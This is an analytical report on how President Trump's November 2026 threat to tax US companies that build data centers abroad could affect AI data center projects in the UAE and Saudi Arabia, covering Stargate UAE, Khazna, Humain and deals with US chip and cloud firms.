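# Gulf AI data centers after Trump's November 2026 threat to penalize US companies that build abroad

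## What did Trump threaten in November 2026, and has it become policy?

On 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters at the White House that US companies that build data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". The threat matters a good deal to the Arab states of the Gulf because the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were by then building some of the largest AI data centers planned outside the United States, mostly with US chips and US partners. One site in Abu Dhabi, which the US and UAE governments announced together in May 2025, is to reach 5 gigawatts. A US penalty could drive partners away from such projects, or it might not apply to them at all, depending on details that Trump did not give. The White House published no accompanying policy that day.

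An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. Companies use it to train AI models and then run them for users. The chips provide compute, or processing capacity, which a company can own or rent. A company that rents capacity in somebody else's data center is a tenant. Developers usually give the size of a site in units of electrical power, because power limits how many chips can run at once, and because the chips change every few years while the grid connection stays. The units are the megawatt (MW) and the gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a site that drew it around the clock would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year. Developers' figures are not always comparable, because some count only the power that reaches the chips and others include the cooling.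 Planned capacity may also be years away from operating.

Many of the biggest sites belong to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle that run very large cloud data centers worldwide. They have ordinary reasons to build outside the United States. Building near users cuts delays in time-sensitive tasks such as payment processing and avoids the expense of sending large volumes of data over long distances, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). Ina Fried of Axios, quoted in Bragg's *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (2026), also cites reliability and laws that require companies to process data in a particular country or region.

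Those reasons mostly concern services for people nearby. Training is less tied to a place because it can take weeks and doesn't need instant responses, so a company can do it wherever power, land and permits are available soonest. If taxed, a bank's cloud provider in Frankfurt or Dubai would probably pay or sell the site, because it can't easily serve its customers from Ohio, while a company might move a training site.

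### The press conference of 20 November

The press conference was Trump's first since the midterm elections, and he had just returned from Asia, where he met China's Xi Jinping and Russia's Vladimir Putin, according to CBS News' *Trump holds White House news conference after meeting Xi and Putin* (2026). It lasted nearly an hour and a half, Rosenberg (2026) wrote in *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference*, and covered many subjects besides data centers.

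Trump said "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers" abroad, but immediately added, "If they do that, they can," and threatened a "tremendous tax" on those that do. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) also quotes him promising "tremendous penalties" for companies that try. Reuters quotes a slightly different sentence, about "our companies" building "outside of our country", and the news accounts all describe the threat as aimed at US companies. On that reading, it does not target Gulf companies that build in the Gulf, at least not directly.

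Taken literally, the first sentence is a ban, and the second replaces it with a charge that a company may pay if the foreign site is worth it. But Trump then said that "we're not allowing" data centers to go abroad, and that his administration would not let a proposed project in Finland proceed. It would therefore be rash for a company to rely on having the option to pay. A tax might change very little if the rate were low, whereas a ban would rule out foreign sites altogether. As Mollman notes, Trump did not explain how the tax would work, which companies it would cover or when it would start. It is also unclear whether half-built sites would count.

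He also called the threat "a breaking story" and said, "I haven't even said that to my people," before adding that he was telling his officials now. If that is accurate, no department had a draft policy when he spoke.

His stated reason was that without the restriction, "China will take all of them". He did not explain how. He may have meant that the whole industry would move overseas, as he thinks chipmaking did. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) quotes him calling the loss of chipmaking "very destructive to our country". Or he may have meant that Chinese users would end up with the compute. That worry has some basis. US law does not let chipmakers sell their most advanced AI chips directly to China, but companies there have kept using them by renting capacity in countries that can import them legally, Reuters reported. A tax on US builders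 is an odd remedy for this, though, because it would not affect data centers with non-US owners, who may well be less careful about their tenants than a hyperscaler answerable to the US government.

### The Finnish example

Finland was the only concrete case. Trump did not name the company, but Google had said in September that it would invest €13 billion across four data center sites there, as Stan points out. Trump had already objected to that plan on 14 September, when he wrote on Truth Social that he was "not happy" with it and wanted Google to reconsider. He attributed the company's choice to the difficulty of getting permits in the United States, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press.

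Finnish Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said the next day that he was not very worried by the comments and did not expect Google to pull out, according to Suopanki's *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi* (2026). President Alexander Stubb told AFP that the investment would be good for relations between the two countries, according to Kaleva's *Googlen Suomen-investoinnit ovat hyväksi Suomen ja USA:n suhteelle, sanoo Stubb AFP:lle* (2026). In November Trump was still speaking of a company that wanted to build in Finland, which suggests that two months of his objections had not changed the plan. The threat was also less sudden than the line about his officials makes it sound, because Trump had already complained about the plan and only the tax was new.

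This example is awkward for the Gulf because Finland is a NATO ally of the United States, and the alliance did not keep Trump from singling it out, the only country he named this way. He took a similar position on a new AI program with Australia, India and Japan, which he said the United States would join only "on a limited basis". "We're keeping it in this country," he said.

The accounts by Newsweek, Axios, the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters mention neither the Gulf nor an exemption for allies. That is fairly weak evidence about what was said in a session of nearly ninety minutes, since a short news story could easily have left out a passing reference to Abu Dhabi. Reporters would have been less likely to overlook an explicit exemption, because it would have been the first real detail of the plan. However, Trump's own administration had publicly backed the Abu Dhabi campus eighteen months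 earlier, so a penalty without exceptions would fall on projects it had helped to announce.

### Opposition to data centers in the United States

Trump made the threat while trying to persuade Americans to accept data centers that many did not want. According to Bragg, the country had about 4,000 in operation in December 2025 and almost 3,000 more under construction or planned. Residents object to the demand on the electricity supply, higher utility bills and the effects on the local environment.

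Bragg cites a count by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks US elections, of 53 ballot measures on data centers in 13 states up to November 2026. Voters favored limiting development in 52 of them. The count is better evidence of what happens to a developer once a local fight starts than of what the average American thinks, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, and 37 states had none.

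Democrats took control of Congress in the early November midterms, and hostility to data centers was a potent issue in the campaign, the AP reported in ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Bragg writes that Democratic challengers used AI policy against Republicans they unseated in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. It is much harder to say how many votes data centers moved, because a president's party usually loses ground in midterms anyway and "AI policy" covers much more than data centers.

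None of this changed Trump's position. In August he had told Americans to embrace data centers or end up "backwards and poor", a phrase in the headline of The National's *'Let data reign'* (2026). On 20 November he urged communities to bargain instead of refusing. "Make them pay you," he said. He argued that data centers would lower local taxes and that electricity would get cheaper because the companies would build their own supply. *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026) quotes this passage at length. He gave two examples without naming the projects. He said builders in Louisiana were paying teachers $50,000 to get a project approved, and residents somewhere else were getting $10,000 each. Whether or not he described those deals accurately, companies had begun to offer more. The AP describes promises to take fewer public subsidies, keep fewer secrets and put more money into host communities.

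The threat and the appeal are partly consistent. If building abroad becomes expensive, companies need American sites more, and American towns can demand more in return for their consent. But penalizing foreign data centers does not get American ones approved. Local refusals had become a bottleneck for the industry, according to the AP, and Trump himself had blamed US permits for Google's interest in Finland. The policy therefore depends on companies and towns reaching agreements. If towns keep refusing and foreign sites carry a penalty, some computing capacity will arrive late or not at all, making it harder for the US to stay ahead of China.

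### From remark to policy

The White House posted its own summary of the briefing that evening. The full title of *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026) also mentions deal-making on healthcare but not data centers. The summary does include the data center remarks, Stan reports, but none of the White House's releases that Friday set out a policy. Their inclusion is some evidence that staff did not regard the threat as a slip, since they could easily have left it out. But the summary adds no rate or definition, and it obliges nobody to do anything.

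Headlines differed on how firm Trump's threat was. Axios wrote that he "floats" a tax, the AP that he "plans to penalize" companies, and The Next Web that he "will tax" them. All three reports rely on the same few sentences from the same afternoon. The stronger verbs do not reflect any further information about what the administration meant to do, though The Next Web's headline alone could lead a reader to think a decision had been made.

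Trump's remarks at the press conference had no legal effect, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose federal taxes. Bragg notes that Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress for a law or try to penalize companies under his existing powers. Getting a law passed had just become harder, with a Democratic majority about to take office. Trump said he was ready to veto its bills, though he saw room for agreement on healthcare, tax incentives for film and television, and perhaps immigration. Rosenberg's account of these areas of possible agreement does not include a tax on data centers. Democrats might have their own reasons to tax technology companies, but it would be strange for members who had just campaigned against data centers to pass a law that pushes more data centers into their districts.

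On Monday 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to several Southeast Asian countries, as part of a wider effort to stop China from getting them through third countries. By contrast, four days later, no department was acting on Trump's threat, and it had no written text.

Stan wrote on 21 November, so the finding that no policy existed covers only the first day. Officials who first heard of the idea from the podium would need far longer to draft an order or a rule, so the absence of one that weekend is almost no evidence of whether they would later write one.

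They would also have to define "build," and that definition matters more for the Gulf than the tax rate. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster within the Abu Dhabi campus, for OpenAI and other US partners. A penalty on US companies that own foreign data centers might not apply to this arrangement, but one that also covered companies that order or rent the capacity would.

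## Why did Gulf media call the threat an opportunity, and why did others see a risk?

Trump did not define "build", so two journalists in the Gulf could draw opposite conclusions from the same remark. On 23 November, Colin Foreman of MEED, a Dubai business magazine, described the threat as a new risk to data center projects across the region. Three days later, Salim A. Essaid of The National, an English-language daily in Abu Dhabi, described it as a possible opportunity. But Foreman was writing about planned projects, many of which need US chips, US customers or both, while Essaid was writing about the region's own technology companies, which sometimes compete with American ones for the same customers.

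### The case for an opportunity

Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that "Nvidia turmoil and US policy uncertainty" could give regional technology companies an edge. Nvidia is the US company that designs most of the advanced AI chips in use. The claim is fairly modest, since the edge is only a possibility and would go to technology companies, not necessarily to Gulf economies as a whole. These companies could benefit even if Trump never imposes the tax. A bank in Riyadh that is choosing where to run its software for the next five years might already prefer a local provider, which a US tax is less likely to affect.

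The National belongs to International Media Investments, a company owned by the UAE's vice-president, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan. His brother Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, which would be among the first companies to benefit if Essaid is right. These ties are a reason to look for the argument in other sources before treating it as the region's view, though they don't make it wrong.

Essaid's summary names a cause, policy uncertainty, and a result, an edge for regional companies. The reasoning that connects them probably goes like this:

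1. US companies hold back from building their own data centers in the Gulf because they can't tell what a penalty would cost. (Essaid supplies the uncertainty. The response to it is a reconstruction.)
2. Those companies and their customers still need the compute. (Reconstruction.)
3. Gulf-owned companies build the capacity and rent it out. The obvious candidates are Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, and Humain, the AI company that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund backs. (Reconstruction.)
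4. Gulf governments end up owning more of the infrastructure, and can bargain harder with tenants and with Washington. (Reconstruction.)

US companies other than hyperscalers might also hold back. Equinix and Digital Realty, which rent out data center space in many countries, also build and run sites abroad, according to *ترمب* (2026), a Reuters report in the Saudi business daily Al Eqtisadiah. Their business is similar to Khazna's, so a Gulf company could replace them fairly easily. Amazon would be harder to replace because its customers pay for its software as much as for its buildings.

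Demand for compute was outgrowing American sites well before November. Jesse Marks described the problem on 23 September in *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI). OpenAI had announced plans for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, and for another 10 GW of custom chips with the chip designer Broadcom through 2029. The combined 20 GW is four times the full planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. Running around the clock, it would use about 175 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The International Energy Agency now expects the world's data centers to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Marks had cited the agency's earlier projection of 945. Because announced plans are not orders, OpenAI may never build some of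 this capacity.

Meanwhile, Americans' opposition to data centers near their homes was growing. Marks cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed AI data centers in their local area. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in June and July, 61% opposed local data centers, up from 49% four months earlier, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. Both polls were national, so they are better evidence of widespread opposition than the ballot measures.

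Equipment was also a problem, because imports met 71% of US demand for large power transformers in 2023 and the White House has since restricted foreign components in the grid. The International Energy Agency estimated that about a fifth of planned data center projects could face delays if grids did not improve. Some technology executives had proposed data centers in space, and China had opened one under the sea off Shanghai, but Marks expected neither approach to supply enough capacity soon. He concluded that Silicon Valley companies were looking abroad for some of their compute and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE wanted a share of that business.

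A tax on US companies that build abroad would leave all of these constraints in place, so the second step looks sound. But Marks was writing before the threat, about US companies that were exploring a move abroad. The opportunity argument holds only if those companies rent data center space in the Gulf instead of owning it.

Gulf companies wanted to build. In early September, state-backed companies in the UAE were still working on the Abu Dhabi campus despite the US war with Iran, and Humain was planning more than 6 GW in Saudi Arabia, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Humain hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, which would pay for only a small part of the planned capacity. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, but could have difficulty finding customers, according to Hancock's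 *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026).

The threat could help Humain most directly by turning hyperscalers that no longer want their own buildings in Riyadh into potential tenants. But Al Eqtisadiah points out that the Gulf projects also depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI. A partner that fears a penalty on renting may not sign a lease.

The main attraction for governments is probably control. *Silicon Sandstorms*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a Gulf drive toward "AI sovereignty", meaning a state's ability to control its own compute, training data and cloud infrastructure without relying on foreign platforms. A hyperscaler that owns a data center in the Gulf decides who can use it and on what terms. If the hyperscaler instead rents from a state-backed Gulf company, that company can raise the rent when the lease ends, or reserve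 some capacity for domestic users.

Owning the building does not secure the supply of chips, though, because the US government licenses their export. More ownership would therefore give Gulf governments more leverage over their tenants than over Washington. They could turn to China, which RUSI notes has invested heavily in the region's digital infrastructure, including cloud services from Huawei. Using that option as a bargaining tool would be risky, since keeping advanced technology from China is one of the main reasons Washington controls chip exports.

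### The turmoil at Nvidia

Essaid's other reason is harder to turn into an advantage for the Gulf. In November, Nvidia had one problem involving its chief executive and another involving smuggled chips.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, resigned that month after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a person with suspected ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. At the 20 November press conference, Trump said he would love to see Huang get a second chance, Rainey reports. Three days later the board brought him back, citing input from the US government and saying his return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). He had been away for less than two weeks, and had been back for three days when Essaid's report appeared.

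The smuggling problem has lasted longer. Rainey writes that shortly before the press conference, news emerged that Nvidia processors had reached China despite the US ban. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, but that lawmakers signaled their investigation would continue.

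A long absence by Huang might have hurt Gulf buyers. Nvidia's executives decide whose orders to fill first when chips are scarce, and Huang had dealt with the Gulf in person, announcing a sale to Humain in Riyadh in May 2025. His return gives those buyers a familiar seller who also has the president's public support. Nvidia can sell the same chip to Humain or to Amazon, so it has little reason to care who owns a data center. It could therefore argue for sales to Gulf companies even while the White House discourages American companies from building there.

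Rival US chip designers such as AMD might have offered Gulf buyers better terms while Nvidia was distracted. That would be a real advantage, but two weeks is very little time to gain it.

The smuggling inquiry could help the Gulf, because officials who want to know where every chip is may prefer a few large state-backed campuses, with fixed addresses and a government to hold responsible, to dozens of small resellers. But it could just as well lead to tighter rules for every foreign buyer. The Commerce Department's November move against Southeast Asia is a bad sign for the Gulf, since chips could also reach China through there.

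If that happened, Gulf buyers would have no other supplier as good. Trump claimed on 20 November that the United States was ten years ahead of China in chipmaking. That is probably a large exaggeration, but even a lead of two or three years would make a data center full of Chinese chips harder to rent out. The inquiry looks more dangerous than useful to the Gulf, and the leadership crisis ended too quickly to matter much.

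### The case for a risk

MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) values the region's pipeline of planned and ongoing projects at $153 billion. It treats the threat as an added policy risk to that pipeline, meaning a chance that a government will change the rules after investors have committed money. A good deal of the $153 billion has not been spent yet, and developers can still delay or cancel that part.

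MEED's $153 billion pipeline figure may leave out most of the chips. The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's plans total about 11 GW. If the figure includes both in full, it works out to less than $14 billion per gigawatt, and a gigawatt of AI data center usually costs several times that with the chips installed. MEED may instead have counted only some phases of the two programs. Either way, the full cost of Gulf companies' plans is probably well above $153 billion.

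MEED belongs to GlobalData, a British data company, and sells news and project data to businesses that work on construction in the region. It has no obvious stake in G42 or Humain, but its readers benefit when projects go ahead. A contractor that loses work when a site stalls gains little from the prospect that a Gulf company might own the next one.

The threat can slow projects without becoming policy. Developers often borrow against leases that tenants sign in advance. A US tenant that fears a tax penalty may delay signing, or ask for a clause that lets it leave if the penalty takes effect. That makes the lease income less certain, so the bank may charge more interest. One extra percentage point on a $10 billion loan costs $100 million a year. This would have little effect on a nearly finished building with a committed tenant. Later phases of the big campuses are more exposed because developers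 still have to find more of their tenants.

MEED and Essaid could both be right. Suppose, for illustration, that US companies were going to own $60 billion of the pipeline and Gulf companies the other $93 billion. If the US companies drop $30 billion of their share and Gulf companies take over $20 billion of that, the pipeline shrinks to $143 billion, which is bad for contractors, but the Gulf-owned part grows to $113 billion. If Gulf companies can't find the money or the tenants to take over any of the abandoned sites, the pipeline falls to $123 billion and they gain nothing. The outcome depends on how easily Gulf companies can replace American ones.

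Resistance in Washington to Gulf data centers began before the threat. After the May 2025 deals, nine current and former US officials told The New York Times they feared that the deals did too little to keep the technology from benefiting China, and that the world's biggest data centers could be in the Middle East instead of the United States by the end of the decade. The Oman Observer ran the report as *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?* Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, disagreed, saying, "We want American AI to spread."

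In November Trump sounded closer to the worried officials than to his own adviser. Rainey writes that Trump wanted the most advanced AI to stay in American hands, and Mollman reports that he also wanted to keep data center jobs in the US. Both aims are hard to reconcile with the opportunity argument. If US companies rent data centers in Abu Dhabi from Khazna instead of building their own there, the jobs are still abroad and less of the infrastructure is American-owned.

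### Other reactions in the region

There is little sign that Essaid's argument spread widely. Al Bayan, the Dubai government's Arabic daily, ran agency copy on the night of the press conference under the headline *ترامب يهدّد بضرائب على مراكز البيانات بالخارج ويعلن تقدماً في محادثات أوكرانيا* (2026). The headline gives equal weight to the tax and to progress in talks on Ukraine, and the paper filed the story under US news. Al Eqtisadiah's Reuters report, published the same night, warns that a penalty could complicate the building of AI infrastructure worldwide, but it does not mention Humain or any other Gulf company. Pakistan's Express Tribune also emphasized disruption, in its case to US developers' global expansion.

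Al Eqtisadiah had as much reason as The National to look for good news, because its publisher, the Saudi Research and Media Group, has close ties to the Saudi state, which also backs Humain. Its story had no Saudi angle, but probably more because the paper posted it shortly before midnight than because of an editorial judgment about the threat.

The same group publishes Arab News, which had been more hopeful about relations with Washington four months earlier. *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (Arab News, 2026) describes the Gulf states as emerging partners in the physical infrastructure of AI, and treats Secretary of State Marco Rubio's tour of the region as proof that US strategy had changed. On that view, the best response to the threat would be an exemption that let US companies keep building in the Gulf. Essaid's argument depends on almost the opposite, because Gulf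 companies gain an edge when their American competitors are less free to build.

G42 and Humain have good reasons to avoid taking a side in public. Welcoming the threat would annoy the US companies they want as partners and tenants, and criticizing it would annoy a president whose government decides on their export licenses. Silence from either company would therefore be poor evidence of what its executives expect.

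## What had the Gulf states and US companies already agreed to build?

Stargate UAE had 0 MW running two days before Trump's threat, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page in the US research group's directory of large AI data centers, which it compiles from satellite images and company statements. G42 has since reported two finished buildings at the site. Other Gulf projects had reached very different stages by November. Some chips in Saudi Arabia were already serving customers, while several of the biggest figures came from announcements that gave no price. A penalty could do the most damage where the US partner can still withdraw.

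### What Gulf governments want from data centers

Gulf governments expect oil and gas to bring them less money and influence in the coming decades, so they are spending some of today's revenue on an industry that might replace part of it. Soliman (2026) treats this as the main motive in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a Middle East Institute primer. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible UAE export (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). Selling compute abroad effectively exports electricity, which is otherwise hard to send much farther than the neighboring grid. The business is less attractive than oil, though, because chips lose most of their value within several years and the owner then has to buy new ones.

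Governments also want AI for their own armed forces, hospitals and companies. The UAE has released Falcon Arabic, and Humain has ALLaM, both language models built for Arabic. Models like these probably need tens of megawatts at most. The plans are for several gigawatts, so most of that capacity needs foreign customers.

Closer ties with Washington are part of the deal. Hosting US chips and cloud services gives American officials another reason to care about a Gulf state's security. US companies get a base for selling to South Asia and parts of Africa, where they compete with Chinese suppliers. Soliman thinks both sides gain, but that the Gulf states could carry on without Washington by working with Beijing, though this would take longer and be more complicated.

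### The United Arab Emirates

Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The site covers 10 square miles and will use nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building the campus, and several US companies help operate it. The compute is for US hyperscalers and cloud providers that the two governments approve, and the governments agreed to tighten checks on who uses it.

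Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a larger American role than operating in partnership with G42. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* quotes him as saying that "American companies will operate the data centres". The difference matters because the operator decides day to day who can use the machines.

The limit on customers weakens the argument that Gulf companies could profit if US companies stay away. If a US hyperscaler gives up its space on this campus, G42 can rent it only to another US hyperscaler or a company on the approved list.

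The May 2025 agreement set a framework between governments, which is much weaker evidence of future construction than a lease would be. Most of the detailed plans so far concern only 1 GW of the campus's planned 5 GW. At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). It would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year if it ran around the clock, so the later phases also depend on new power stations.

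#### Stargate UAE

Khazna is developing the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, and the project's partners are G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. When they announced the project in May 2025, the partners said that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. If that is right, OpenAI will own neither the building nor the machines inside it.

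Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025. A year later, the developers expected to open the first phase before the end of 2026, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On 8 December 2026, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that the two buildings, with capacity for 200 MW, were complete. Khazna has started commissioning and is mobilizing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

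Before customers can rely on a completed building, engineers must test its power and cooling systems, a stage called commissioning. The campus may therefore end the year with little or nothing running for OpenAI. Still, the developers built 200 MW in about eighteen months, during a war, which is quick for a project of this size.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the full gigawatt will be running by January 2028, which now looks too early. Its most optimistic case assumed that work on eight more buildings would start in December 2025 and that each would take a year and a half. The median added several months for staggered starts. If work on the next phase is only starting in December 2026, the same building time would end in mid-2028 at the earliest. The latest satellite image on the page is from November 2025, so Epoch AI could not have used it to tell whether more construction began after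 that.

Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW will cost about $7.6 billion, including chips, and the whole gigawatt about $37.9 billion. It expects the first two buildings to have as much computing power as about 253,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and the full cluster as much as 2.02 million. The later buildings would provide far more computing per megawatt because they would hold newer chips. At the same price per gigawatt, the 5 GW campus would cost about $190 billion, more than MEED's valuation of the whole Gulf pipeline.

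There is some doubt about who will use the first phase. OpenAI has cut back its plans for other foreign Stargate sites and dropped the brand from newer projects, and the Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly stopped using the name for its first phase, according to a Bloomberg report that Al Eqtisadiah published in September. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was still making good progress on its priorities in the UAE, but did not commit it to a specific number of megawatts. The name change may be only a matter of branding, or it could mean that OpenAI is less interested in the site.

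#### Who pays for Khazna's buildings

G42 is Khazna's main backer. The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX and the US private equity firm Silver Lake became minority shareholders in April 2025, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*, so an American investor already owns a small part of the company building the campus. Khazna has also secured about $2.6 billion for its UAE data centers, MEED reported. That would cover only about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for the first 200 MW, but most of the estimated cost is for chips, which Khazna does not have to pay for.

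Khazna already runs 30 data centers in the UAE and had two more under construction in Abu Dhabi, with a combined 60 MW. Nagraj reports that it is also about to deliver a 100 MW site in the emirate of Ajman. Epoch AI notes that the Ajman site is more than a year late. The Abu Dhabi buildings went up faster.

G42's executives have held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake, Hancock writes, though such talks often come to nothing. Soliman, who also works for the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told her that an American majority would help G42 keep its access to US chips. A sale would also put the Gulf's biggest AI data center landlord under US control, which would be at odds with US policy if Washington were by then penalizing US companies for owning data centers abroad.

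#### Microsoft and Oracle

Microsoft has put more of its own money into the UAE than OpenAI has. It bought a stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in 2024. In November 2025 it said it would spend $15.2 billion in the country from 2023 to 2029, with about $7.3 billion of that spent by the end of 2025. The $7.3 billion includes the G42 stake and more than $4.6 billion for data centers. Microsoft plans to spend the remaining $7.9 billion from 2026 to 2029 but could still reduce that amount.

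Days later Microsoft and G42 announced another 200 MW of capacity through Khazna, to start coming online before the end of 2026. The first phase of the campus is also 200 MW, but the companies announced this capacity separately from Stargate UAE. Khazna supplies the building, and Microsoft runs its own cloud inside. Microsoft is a tenant of Khazna, a shareholder in Khazna's parent and an owner of equipment in the country. Depending on how "build" is defined, a penalty could apply to it in any of these roles.

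Oracle is a partner in Stargate UAE. It is also opening more data centers of its own in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (Nagraj, 2026). The company is wary of publishing their locations because Iran has attacked several data centers in the Gulf.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's program, like the UAE's, centers on one company, but Humain is younger than its UAE counterpart and has built less. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025. Hancock reports that the company aims for 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data center capacity of all kinds in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, so the 2034 target is about thirteen times the country's early 2026 total.

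Even Humain's 2030 target is unsettled. A November press release put it at 3 GW (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). Aramco is bringing its own computing assets, which might explain part of the increase from 1.9 GW. Humain may also be counting cooling and other overhead in one figure and only the chips in the other.

#### The agreements with US companies

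Humain has signed or announced deals with many US companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI (Arab News, *From launch to IPO*, 2026). The first announcements, in 2025, were mostly for hundreds of megawatts. The 2026 versions are often smaller and more detailed, with nearer dates.

AMD has made the most progress. In May 2025 it and Humain announced a plan worth up to $10 billion for 500 MW over five years, and they later formed a joint venture with the network equipment maker Cisco. The venture's first AMD chips are serving customers in Saudi Arabia, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The partners plan to add up to 250 MW, starting in 2027, and to reach up to 1 GW by 2030. Evertiq's account comes from a Humain press release and does not give the capacity now running. That capacity is probably small, since a company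 with 50 or 100 MW running would likely advertise it.

Nvidia's original deal was also for up to 500 MW, starting with 18,000 chips. In October 2026 Humain announced an expansion of up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Deliveries were to start in the last quarter of the year, with a newer generation of chips following in 2027. Humain did not publish a contract value. Well over half of the new capacity, 50 MW, is for a single US customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

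Amazon and Humain talked in May 2025 of investing more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", and in November 2025 of putting up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh. By September 2026 Amazon was promising up to 50 MW by 2028, according to Al Eqtisadiah. Humain's Nvidia plan uses roughly 3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 150,000 chips would need about 470 MW, and 50 MW would run about 16,000 chips. Amazon's own chips use less power than Nvidia's, so the gap between the two plans is somewhat smaller than this suggests. The 50 MW may also be only a first step.

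Humain's agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the largest with a single US tenant and one of the vaguest. The two companies announced a 500 MW data center in November 2025. Hancock lists xAI among Humain's partners in September 2026, but there is no sign that the site is running, and the announcement alone is not good evidence that xAI has committed to years of rent.

Smaller US companies have made looser promises. Reflection AI, a US developer of models that customers can download and run themselves, has agreed that Humain will host its models. The two are only exploring a purchase of compute, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026). Together AI, a San Francisco cloud company, announced a "strategic partnership" with Humain at LEAP, a technology fair in Riyadh, according to Business Wire's *Together AI e HUMAIN formano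 una partnership strategica* (2026). Such a partnership may not include an order.

Microsoft said it would open its "Saudi Arabia East" cloud region to customers in November 2026. The project is one of the clearest cases of a US company building in the Gulf for local users.

These megawatts can't be reliably added together, because a single hall may appear in two or three announcements. AMD and Nvidia supply the chips, Humain and its partners construct the buildings, and xAI or Amazon brings the customers. The chips from October's Nvidia plan, for example, could easily go into a building that Humain has already counted elsewhere.

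#### Oxagon

DataVolt, a Saudi developer, is building a data center campus with Humain at Oxagon, the industrial part of the planned city of Neom on the Red Sea. In February 2025, DataVolt and Neom agreed on an investment of about $5 billion, with 1.5 GW operational by 2028. By September 2026, DataVolt and Humain were starting work on 100 MW, due in 2028, and 1.5 GW had become the planned size of the whole campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The capacity due in 2028 had fallen by more than 90%.

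The first data center will cost $1 billion, and DataVolt wants to sell its compute abroad (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*). Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, may take up to 50 MW, half of the first phase (Telecompaper, *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*). The agreement is only a preliminary framework, but it suggests that not every large customer for Gulf compute has to be American.

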